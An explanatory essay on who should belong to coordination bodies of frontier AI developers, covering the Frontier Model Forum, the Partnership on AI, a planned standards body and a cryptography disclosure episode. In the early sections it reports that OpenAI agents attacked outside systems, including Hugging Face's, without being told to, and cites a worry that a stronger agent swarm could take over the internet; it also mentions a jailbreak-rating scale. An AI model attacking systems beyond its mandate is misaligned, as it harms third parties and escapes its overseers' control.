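# Closed or consultative: who belongs to coordination bodies among frontier AI developers

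## What a coordination body does and the ways of belonging to one

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The usual American examples are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. A coordination body is a standing organisation through which such rivals share information, agree on standards or align their conduct. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is one such body. A second may follow, as OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

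Some people would admit only the leading developers to coordination bodies, while others would add smaller rivals, academics, civil-society groups or governments. Much of the disagreement depends on what the members are supposed to do together and on what "belonging" means, which could be having a vote or only being invited to comment.

### Why rivals would coordinate

Safety work takes time and money, and a company that delays a release to do more of it may lose ground to one that does not. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, follows earlier work by Amanda Askell and colleagues in treating this as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would gain if all took more care, but each believes that it does better by defecting. He grants that the companies have made public commitments to safety, but argues that competition can push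 safety spending down whether or not anyone intends it.

On 28 July 2026 employees of several competing developers described the problem in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,224 a day later (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and institutional tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the stage at which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. They did not call for a pause, but wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, their reason is that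 every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist yet.

Among the senior signatories, Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. But the signatories agree on less than their number might suggest. In personal comments collected by The Decoder, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI says he does not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in. The letter is therefore good evidence that people in rival firms recognise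 the problem, but it gives rather weak support to any one solution.

Amodei made the longer argument in September. For years he had relied on what he calls a race to the top, in which a careful company succeeds commercially and others copy its practices, and he still believes in it. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had decided their choice. Those companies then tend to take an interest in the practice. A coordination body would be unnecessary if example were enough, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for thinking that it no longer is. The first, he writes, is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build the next ones. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents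 attacked outside computers that nobody had told them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same defects could take over the internet.

Amodei proposes three steps. First, every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, which Anthropic has committed to do on its own. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies can keep training models but must take long enough to secure them, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous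 behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. A company can take only the first step alone. The second requires competitors to act together, and Amodei concedes that parts of it are legally difficult and will require government support.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that there is a commercial race but distrusts him, pointing out that Anthropic is currently winning that race and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection has force even if Amodei is entirely sincere, because a slowdown that keeps every company in its present place benefits whoever is in front. The coordination problem remains, but the objection raises doubt about whether the leading companies should be the ones to solve it.

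How hard the problem is depends on what the companies want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so a bare promise to slow down is worthless. Some developers describe different preferences. An article in Lawfare quotes one market leader as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". A firm that means this is in an assurance game, where it wants to match its rival.

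Invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that for each of two firms a joint slowdown is worth 3, a joint race 1, and slowing down alone 0. If racing alone is worth 4, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If racing alone is worth only 2, because the firm wants the lead but also fears an accident, the best choice depends on the rival. If the firm thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from slowing down and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it slows down when *p* is above one half. A coordination body can raise *p* by letting each firm see what the other is doing. This visibility does not reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, which takes penalties or a law.

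A third possibility is that a laggard will not pause when the leader does. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, summarises a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one of its four outcomes, both prefer to pause but fear being cheated, as in the assurance game. In another, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up, and trust among the leaders does not help with that.

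Companies do sometimes slow down alone despite the pressure, at least briefly and after an accident of their own, though doing so before an accident is harder. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its own model training, Axios reported.

### Four tasks and what each needs

Coordination covers several activities, and they make different demands on the membership.

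The least ambitious thing a coordination body can do is share warnings. The FMF's members have a voluntary agreement, announced in March 2025, to pass safety information to one another. This requires secrecy, because an account of how somebody got round a model's safeguards would help an attacker as much as it helps other developers close the gap. It may also embarrass the company that reports it. Members therefore have to trust one another, and each new member is one more place from which a report can leak. But the exchange is useful even with only two firms. Felstead remarks that very few details of the FMF's mechanism are public. That is to be expected of such a scheme, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell how much the firms share.

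Writing common standards takes more expertise than any small group has. The FMF has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get a model to ignore its safeguards. Many companies and evaluators already have their own scales, and the FMF wants one that teams at different firms can use. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the FMF is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then. A standard mostly fails if only its drafters use it, and the FMF has little need for secrecy here because it plans to publish the result.

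Auditors and certifiers need to be independent of the companies they assess. Frontier developers do much of their own safety testing, so the company that built a model is often also its main examiner, a problem that Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would address this by accrediting outside auditors, among other tasks, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese report on The Information's coverage. But the conflict of interest would remain if the audited companies controlled the organisation that decides who may audit them, because auditors who want to keep working would have a reason to be lenient.

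The example of an agreement to slow down is still only a conditional promise, quoted by Lawfare. Such an agreement needs coverage, the share of relevant developers that the rules bind. Three firms can benefit from sharing a warning among themselves, but if only those three slow down, a fourth may take the lead. The agreement also needs verification, and the comparison with arms control is discouraging. According to The New Indian Express, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. Similarly, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where a model is answering users' questions. This is presumably why Amodei puts evaluators inside the companies first and agreement between the companies second.

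These needs conflict. A small membership helps secrecy, a large one helps coverage, and involving people who are not members helps independence. Someone who argues for a closed group may be thinking of incident reports while their opponent is thinking of audits, in which case they hardly disagree.

AI developers can cooperate in some ways without a coordination body. In a 2025 pilot, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models directly. Felstead thinks such direct dealings are the better route to binding commitments and hands-on technical exchange, while an intermediary like the FMF is more suited to broad principles, joint policy statements and some information sharing. The case for a standing body is therefore strongest when a handful of private deals would not achieve the goal, such as a common standard or a slowdown that has to include every developer near the frontier.

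### Who decides and who is heard

Participation in a coordination body ranges from voting to public comment. Those with a vote help decide the rules, who may join, and what happens to members that break the rules. Those with a seat but no vote can attend and argue, but others make the decision. Access to confidential information lets people see incident reports, test results or unreleased models, whether or not anyone asks for their opinion. A formal right to be consulted requires members to seek certain people's views at a fixed point before deciding and, in stronger versions, to answer in writing. Public comment is the weakest form of participation, since anyone may write in but members may ignore what they receive.

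The order is only rough, because knowledge and power don't always go together. Amodei's embedded evaluators would see almost everything. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a passage in which he has them checking "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. They would verify and report, but they would have no vote. A small developer that could vote on a standards committee but couldn't see its rivals' incident reports would be in the opposite position, and might well have less influence than the evaluators.

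Membership is closed when only firms that meet criteria set by the existing members may join, and only those firms decide. A body is consultative when its members decide but must hear outsiders through a fixed procedure. A body can therefore be both, although the two words are often used as opposites. The FMF comes close with its jailbreak scale, since outsiders may comment on the scale but the organisation makes the decision. However, one round of comments is weaker than a standing duty to consult, because members who invite comments on this draft need not invite them on the next.

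"Open" causes a similar confusion. Open membership in the full sense means that any interested organisation may join on published terms and then take part in decisions. In November 2026, Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration with pledges on early warnings and common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it remains open to new endorsements, but a company that signs next year will be endorsing a text that others wrote.

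Four arrangements show how much the forms of coordination and membership can vary. The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings technology companies together with universities, civil-society groups and media organisations. The FMF is a non-profit of frontier developers, whose members in Felstead's 2025 list were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a body tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies on internal controls and outside audit, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord is a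 text rather than an organisation, but it is included here because its signatories have agreed to meet and set standards.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who is heard | What binds members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Its board of directors | Partner organisations from industry, universities, civil society and the media | Little; its guidance is voluntary |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member firms, admitted under the forum's own criteria | Anyone, through public comment, on at least one draft standard | A voluntary agreement to share information |
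| SAFA (planned) | Not settled; Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are designing it | Not settled | Not settled; the plans cover testing, incident reports and the accreditation of auditors |
| White House Accord | Each company for its own models; the signatories together for shared standards | Outside auditors or evaluators, who report to a committee of the company's board | A public promise without legal force |

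The last column raises a complication for SAFA, because a company may come under rules it had no part in writing. 李 reports that SAFA's planners do not expect to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone may download and run) in the first round of evaluations, but those companies could fall under SAFA's standards once their models reach a capability threshold that SAFA itself would set. For such a developer, a right to be heard before SAFA sets the threshold could be more valuable than a vote afterwards.

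Judging by what their organisers have made public, none of the four commits anyone to slow down. In December 2026, officials and the Accord's signatories met to set dates for matters concerning auditors, internal controls and board committees, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. There is still no body to coordinate a slowdown, which is the task the July signatories wanted tools for and the one that most needs wide coverage.

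## The case for a closed body of leading developers

A slowdown eventually needs wide coverage, but it may be better to start with a small membership. A handful of firms near the frontier might reach an agreement sooner than fifty organisations would. They build similar models and so understand one another's problems. They may also share information that they would withhold from a larger group, and each has a fair chance of noticing if another breaks the agreement.

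### Why small groups get things done

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic argument about group size in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He studied collective goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped provide them. In a large group, one member's contribution hardly affects whether the group gets the good, so each member is tempted to let others contribute. In a small group, one member may gain enough from the good to provide it alone, and if several have to contribute, each can see who has not.

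Suppose that a new way of testing models costs 15 to develop and is worth 100 to the industry. If five firms share the benefit equally, each gains 20, so any one of them would profit even if it paid the full cost. If fifty firms share it, each gains only 2 and none would. But the example assumes that more firms means a smaller benefit for each, which is often false of safety information. A firm that learns how users got round a rival's safeguards loses nothing when another firm learns it too. If each firm gains 20 however many there are, this part of Olson's argument gives no reason to limit membership.

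His point about noticing is more useful here. If one of five equal contributors drops out, the total falls by 20%, but if one of fifty does, it falls by only 2%, which the others may put down to chance. This works well for money but less well for warnings, because a firm that has found no dangerous flaw and a firm that is hiding one both send nothing. Five rivals would still need some way to look inside one another's companies, such as the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes, before they could take silence to mean that no flaw had been found.

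Small numbers also simplify bargaining. Five firms form 10 pairs, while fifty form 1,225. Where a decision needs everyone's consent, each added firm is also another possible veto. Olson cited the sociologist John James, who found in one sample that subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. These figures are only suggestive, since an organisation may keep a committee small when it expects the committee to make decisions.

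James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, also from 1965, helps explain when a group should stop growing. A club good is something members can share while excluding others, such as a swimming pool. The tenth family to join lowers everyone's bill and hardly gets in the way, but the hundredth saves the others almost nothing and makes the pool more crowded. The club should admit families until the saving from one more no longer makes up for the crowding.

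In a body of AI developers, crowding mainly means slower decisions and a greater risk of leaks. But a new member may contribute more than its fee by reporting attacks that nobody else has seen. The theory therefore supports some limit on membership, though the limit could be quite high for writing standards and much lower for exchanging secrets. The theory also covers only the members' gains and losses, so it leaves out how the public is affected by the number of firms the developers admit.

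### Secrets and the number of firms that hold them

The best argument for a closed group is that a smaller membership is less likely to leak confidential reports. Suppose each member has an independent 2% chance of leaking a given report. With *n* members, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10% for 5 members and 64% for 50.

By the same formula, five members who exchange ten reports also have a 64% chance of leaking at least one, because they have fifty chances to leak. The extra risk from each new member falls as the body grows. The sixth member adds about 1.8 percentage points to the risk that a secret leaks and the fiftieth about 0.7, because by then the secret has probably got out. A body that wants to keep secrets therefore has to start small, since removing a few members from a large one reduces the risk only slightly.

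Treating leaks as independent is a strong assumption, and dropping it can narrow or widen the gap in risk between five members and fifty. If all the members use the same software and one flaw exposes them all, the gap narrows. In the extreme case, where either every member leaks or none does, the chance of a leak is 2% for both sizes. But a spy looks for the weakest member, and a body that grows is likely to take in firms with smaller security teams. Members of a larger body may also be less careful, since a leaker among fifty is harder to identify than one among five.

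The 2% risk per member matters as much as the number of members. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. At that level a company can resist ordinary attacks but not espionage by a foreign state. If such a state had an independent 20% chance of success against each of five members, it would have a 67% chance of getting the secret, slightly more than with fifty members at 2% each. Better security at the existing members would then do more to protect the secret than a shorter membership list.

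A body can also give different people different amounts of information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes a proposal for developers to publish some results of biological safety tests, share others only with trusted experts and keep the rest private. With such tiers, an outsider can learn enough to comment on a decision without receiving the details that would help an attacker.

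### The Frontier Model Forum in practice

The FMF, a small body with entry conditions that has existed since July 2023, is the closest thing to a working example. Its four founders set three conditions for joining in their announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. By June 2025, the conditions on the FMF's *Membership* page were considerably more specific.

| Subject | What a firm had to do in July 2023 | What a firm had to do by June 2025 |
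|---|---|---|
| Capability | Develop and deploy frontier models | Show the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale |
| Safety commitments | Demonstrate a strong commitment by technical and institutional means | Publicly acknowledge the risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them |
| Internal review | No separate condition | Show that it reviews safety throughout a model's life and that a review may delay or suspend deployment |
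| Research | No separate condition | Support safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of social impact |
| Contribution | Join in common projects and support the forum | Take part in workshops and activities, and help to fund the FMF for at least three years |

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) first defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this excluded every model on the market, including their own. The FMF's *Our mission* page now has a more workable definition, which covers any model that outperforms, on common benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities, all other models that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A firm can therefore be nearly a year behind the leaders and still qualify. The FMF says it chose a broad definition to include more firms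 that could contribute.

The later conditions are looser on capability and stricter on safety. Anyone can check whether a company has published its guidelines, but judging whether its reviews could stop a launch depends on evidence that the applicant shows to the FMF. A review process that has never delayed anything could still pass, because the condition requires only that it may cause delays.

The FMF is legally an American business association, funded by member fees. Its operating revenue was about $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, came from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The annual report lists six members of the board that oversees the organisation, one representing each firm, and most of them work in policy or public affairs. They are well placed to agree on principles and publications, but it is less clear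 that they could commit their companies to delaying a model.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in May 2024, when it announced that they had shown they were building toward or deploying frontier models and had a record of building in safety measures. The FMF's December 2025 annual report still listed both on the board. By 22 November 2026, its home page named only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is weak evidence that Amazon and Meta have left, because the page may show only the founders, and the FMF's list of news and publications up to July 2026 contains no notice of a departure. These sources leave it unclear whether the FMF, which is distinguished mainly by who belongs to it, now has four members or six.

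The information-sharing agreement, which all members signed in March 2025, is the FMF's most substantial achievement as a closed group. It lets members tell one another about vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data; threats, meaning attempts to break into models or tamper with them; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* (Hindustan Times, April 2026) reported that three of the members were also using the FMF to share information about Chinese firms copying their models.

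The agreement came twenty months after the founders announced that sharing information was one of their aims. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the staff spent about a year of that time working out the scope with the members' experts and lawyers. This doesn't fit well with the claim that small groups bargain quickly, since the Forum had only its four founders and the two firms that joined in May 2024. A larger group might have taken longer still.

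Most of what outsiders can see is written guidance. By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as security for AI agents and the thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The FMF also supports the AI Safety Fund, which gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grantee, SecureBio, built a test of 322 questions about laboratory work on viruses, and researchers and regulators outside the member firms can use it. SecureBio's work also shows that some of the relevant expertise is outside the leading developers.

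FMF members exchange warnings privately. In testimony to a House subcommittee in June, Meserole (2026) distinguished between the FMF's public website and its confidential channel for sharing information about capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats. The publications list has no reports on individual incidents, so readers cannot tell from it whether a warning has ever changed what a member did.

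The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) offers a reasonable answer to this complaint. It argues that information sharing, incident reporting and incident response are separate tools, and that a mechanism that confuses them may be too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight. A channel between engineers at rival firms is meant to help them fix problems, and they may write less frankly if they expect the public to read their messages. But this argument justifies the channel only as part of a system in which somebody else receives incident reports and can demand changes.

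The founders did promise to include outsiders through an advisory board. In July 2023 they said they would establish the board "over the coming months", with members from diverse backgrounds, to help guide the FMF's strategy. They repeated the promise that October in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, and it remained on the FMF's *Our purpose* page in May 2024. The later account of the FMF's governance mentions only the director and the operating board, and the annual report doesn't mention an advisory board either, so it appears that the founders never created one.

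The FMF consults outsiders at its own discretion, as with the jailbreak scale. Outside biosafety experts, for instance, joined its regular working-group meetings, which informed three of its briefs. The AI Safety Fund also became less independent, though for a more innocent reason. The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first, with an advisory committee that included independent experts, and the FMF began managing it directly after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

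### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic recently and separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A closed body is supposed to handle secrets of this kind. In a joint statement of 5 December, the two companies wrote that they had promptly told the US government and had consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. By their account, the government was the first outsider to know. They have withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so the public can't check how promptly they reported them.

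On 2 December, the National Security Agency publicly urged the operators and suppliers of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Later that day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's guidance in a joint statement, as Anews' *Major US tech firms back government push for post-quantum encryption* (2026) reports.

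At least one of these firms had learned more than the public. "Yes, we were briefed on something", wrote Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, in a post quoted in La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. He added that he could not yet give all the details. He did not say there who had briefed Cloudflare or when, and the other firms that signed the joint statement may not have received the same briefing. The next day, Channel NewsAsia reported, officials met the signatories of the White House Accord and repeated the government's view that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Meta and Nvidia attended, although neither had signed the joint statement.

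The eight signatories are a different group from the FMF. Five have been FMF members, but Apple, Cloudflare and Oracle have not, and Meta did not sign. Most of the eight run devices, networks or data centres where engineers will have to replace the old cryptography. The findings seem to fall under the FMF's "capabilities of concern", and OpenAI and Anthropic may have used the FMF's channel, but their statement mentions only the government as a recipient. The episode is therefore good evidence for keeping the details of a dangerous finding within a small group. It is weaker evidence that the group should consist of frontier developers, since the people who needed to know were those who could make repairs.

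Telling more people before 2 December would have carried a serious risk. The NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read once they had the means, and a leaked method might have let them read it before anyone had upgraded. Even a hint about which systems are weak is enough for a capable attacker to know where to look. However, two teams had found the weaknesses independently, so a third could probably do so without any leak, and OpenAI and Anthropic point out that other countries have research labs too. Secrecy in such a case gives people time to replace the weak systems, and is valuable only if they do so.

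Telling a somewhat wider circle earlier might have helped. According to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026), the NSA warned that some security features in hardware and firmware are difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A manufacturer with a few months' notice could perhaps have changed a design before shipping more devices. Cloudflare moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027 only on 3 December. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had known for longer, now aim to finish upgrading their systems in the first half of 2027.

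Independent experts could also have made the warning easier to judge. Cybernews' *No longer a drill* describes days of unconfirmed rumours that AI labs had broken RSA, a common encryption method. It reports that experts blamed Anthropic's initial silence for spreading panic. Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other common method, was at risk. The cryptography researcher Nadim Kobeissi took the warnings seriously but considered a break of 256-bit curves only a hypothesis. Without the findings, readers have no good way to decide between Prince's view and Kobeissi's.

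Anthropic handled some other results differently that same week. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reports that it showed outside cryptographers drafts of several papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer standards, before publishing them. Those papers had no practical consequences for today's systems, so sharing them carried little risk. The companies could have shown the details of the dangerous findings to a few independent cryptographers under a promise of confidentiality, but their joint statement mentions no such review. If each party had a 2% chance of leaking, adding five reviewers to five informed organisations would raise the chance of a leak from 10% to 18%. That is a real increase in risk, but the public would have had an assessment from someone other than the companies that made the discovery and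 the government they told.

### Members judge their own successors

A closed body has to decide whom to let in, so a firm hoping to overtake the leaders must ask them for admission. The FMF's founders wrote the original criteria, and members' representatives oversee the organisation that applies the current ones. If membership brings early warnings or a say in common standards, the members have a commercial reason to refuse a serious competitor. They could also exclude it in good faith, because a new company cannot have a long safety record, and three years of financial support is a larger burden for a start-up than for Google.

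But there is a good reason to let members choose who joins. A firm that shares information about how to defeat its own safeguards needs to trust whoever receives it, and an applicant's record and willingness to contribute are relevant to that trust. The FMF also hasn't applied its capability condition very strictly. *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026, two years after Amazon joined, its AI chief Peter DeSantis conceded that its models "haven't been at the frontier". Amazon can still qualify as a firm that deploys other developers' models at scale. However, it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, so the decision to admit Amazon is weak evidence of how the members would treat a rival with no such ties.

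In more than three years the FMF has announced two new members. Its publications list contains no record of applications or refusals, so outsiders cannot tell whether few firms applied or the members turned others away. For example, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, but neither has appeared among the FMF's members, and it is unclear whether either applied.

The members could answer much of this objection without giving anyone else a vote. An independent evaluator could apply the capability condition, because it compares a firm's models with others that have been on the market for a year. The members could also give written reasons for a refusal and let someone with no commercial interest hear an appeal, though the published criteria provide for neither. Competition law may also limit how far rivals can shut a firm out of something it needs to compete.

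Even fair admission rules could exclude the developer whose behaviour the members would most want to change, and no appeal could solve that problem. Suppose that a developer is careless, has published no safety guidelines and would never let a review delay a launch. The FMF would be right to refuse it access to other firms' secrets, but the same rules would exclude it from the members' talks if they were trying to agree on a slowdown.

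## The case for open membership or wide consultation

A developer that the members turn away has no say in the rules. Neither does anyone who could never have applied, including most of the people a frontier model could harm. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in deciding how OpenAI tested the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

### Why outsiders want a say

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Suppose that another month of testing would cost the members of a closed body 20 and prevent expected damage worth 100, of which they would bear only 10. Even honest members would skip the testing, although society as a whole would be 80 better off with it. Outsiders could change the decision if they had enough votes, and even a right to be heard would let them make the members explain it.

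Outsiders may also notice mistakes that company reviewers miss. Suppose each reviewer of a safety standard has a 40% chance of missing a certain flaw. If five company reviewers made their errors independently, all five would miss it only 1% of the time. But they read the same papers and may have worked at one another's companies, so they probably share some blind spots. In the extreme case, they either all catch the flaw or all miss it, and the risk stays at 40%. Adding one outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would then reduce the risk to 16%, while adding a sixth company reviewer would not reduce it at all. This argument supports including different kinds of reviewer, but it doesn't require many of them.

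Self-interest is harder to correct. According to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, the companies profiting from AI are writing their own rules, which critics compare to relying on the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. A rule can favour the companies that wrote it without looking unfair. For example, if every new model needed a $5 million audit, Google could easily afford it, but a start-up might not survive the cost. Firms that had no part in writing such a rule also have less reason to accept it.

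Advocates of open membership or wide consultation want different things. When the digital rights group Access Now joined the Partnership on AI, it wrote that ethical principles were only a first step and had to be accompanied by binding safeguards. Academics and professional evaluators mostly ask for access to evidence and freedom to publish. Developers and supporters of open-weight models care more about keeping the field open to newcomers. Many of them signed a 2023 statement, organised by Mozilla, that rejected the idea that tight proprietary control is the only way to make AI safe. The statement was about releasing models, but its argument that more scrutiny finds more faults also applies to standards.

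These groups could all demand membership in the same body and then vote against one another. A rights group may want to ban a use of AI, while an open-weight developer may want fewer restrictions than the leading companies would accept.

### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is the longest trial of broad membership. Amazon, Facebook, Google, Google's subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. They planned to do research and recommend good practice on subjects such as fairness, transparency and reliability. According to Fortune (2016), they did not intend to lobby governments.

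The Partnership on AI (PAI) began with six directors from companies and six from non-profits, and its bylaws require the numbers to be equal. PAI's *Transparency and Governance* explains that the directors approve the strategy but do not decide what individual projects conclude, so that the companies cannot suppress findings that might cost them money. Any organisation may apply to join at any time, but the board must approve each application, so PAI isn't fully open.

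The equal split protects the non-profits from being outvoted on strategy, but it doesn't let them make Amazon or Google follow PAI's voluntary guidance. The Centre for Internet and Society raised this problem early, in *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*. By May 2017 the partners included eBay, Intel and Sony as well as the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch, and the Centre wondered how much influence the two advocacy groups would have when their views threatened the companies' business interests.

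PAI kept growing anyway. In 2024 it reported 126 partners in 16 countries, according to the *Partnership on AI* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. It had more trouble keeping members across political divides. The Chinese search company Baidu joined in October 2018 and left in 2020. Press reports at the time attributed its departure to the cost of membership, though US-China relations were also worsening.

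Access Now resigned from PAI in October 2020, after about a year, and made two complaints in its letter. The first was that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" and that PAI had not changed the companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. The second was that the partners disagreed so deeply that their publications were of little use to Access Now, which wanted an outright ban on facial recognition. A stronger voice for non-profits might have resolved the first complaint, but even a perfectly fair procedure would probably not have resolved the second, since an organisation that includes companies selling a technology is unlikely to call for banning it.

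One resignation is limited evidence about an organisation with so many partners. PAI's executive director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that PAI worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour. Outsiders could not easily check this, because PAI rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers.

The PAI work most likely to have affected company conduct is its 2023 framework for synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video made or altered by AI. Early supporters included Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok, and PAI has since published case studies in which supporters describe how they label such material. The public can compare these descriptions with what the companies do. But the descriptions are self-reported, and governments were already pressing many of the supporters to label AI-generated images, so it is hard to tell what PAI caused.

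The pressure over facial recognition clearly came from outside PAI. Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, all founders of PAI, stopped or restricted sales of the technology to the police in June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd.

A kinder view is that PAI was mainly meant to get people talking. The MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI* praises it for bringing together people who often disagree and would otherwise rarely meet. That is reasonable for a forum, but a body needs much more than that to restrain its members.

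### Entry, votes and fees in other open bodies

Some open bodies have a narrower purpose. MLCommons, a non-profit founded in 2020, runs benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing AI systems. Companies pay to join, while academics can take part for free. Its technical working groups generally look for consensus, and if they can't reach it, they vote, with each organisation getting one vote. A small firm therefore has the same formal say as Google on a technical question, provided it can spare someone to attend the meetings.

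IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 founding members. It brings together companies, universities and research organisations that favour open development of AI, and it expects them to contribute to shared projects. Their shared view of openness makes agreement easier, but it gives developers that keep their models closed little reason to join, so the alliance could have many members and still leave out one side of the debate.

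The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts software projects used by competing companies, has separate rules for paid membership and technical work. Its Agentic AI Foundation, launched in December 2025, looks after tools for AI agents, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other software. Anyone may propose changes to the code, and the projects' technical leaders decide what to accept. Companies pay for membership in tiers, and the top tier at launch included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

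Paid membership tiers can make an open body unequal. In a common Linux Foundation arrangement, each top-tier member appoints a director, while the lowest-tier members together elect a few. A hypothetical foundation might have 8 large firms in the top tier and 40 small ones in the lowest tier, which together elect three directors. The large firms would then hold 8 of the 11 seats and control the budget, even though anyone could join on published terms. Each large firm would have about 13 times the representation of a small one.

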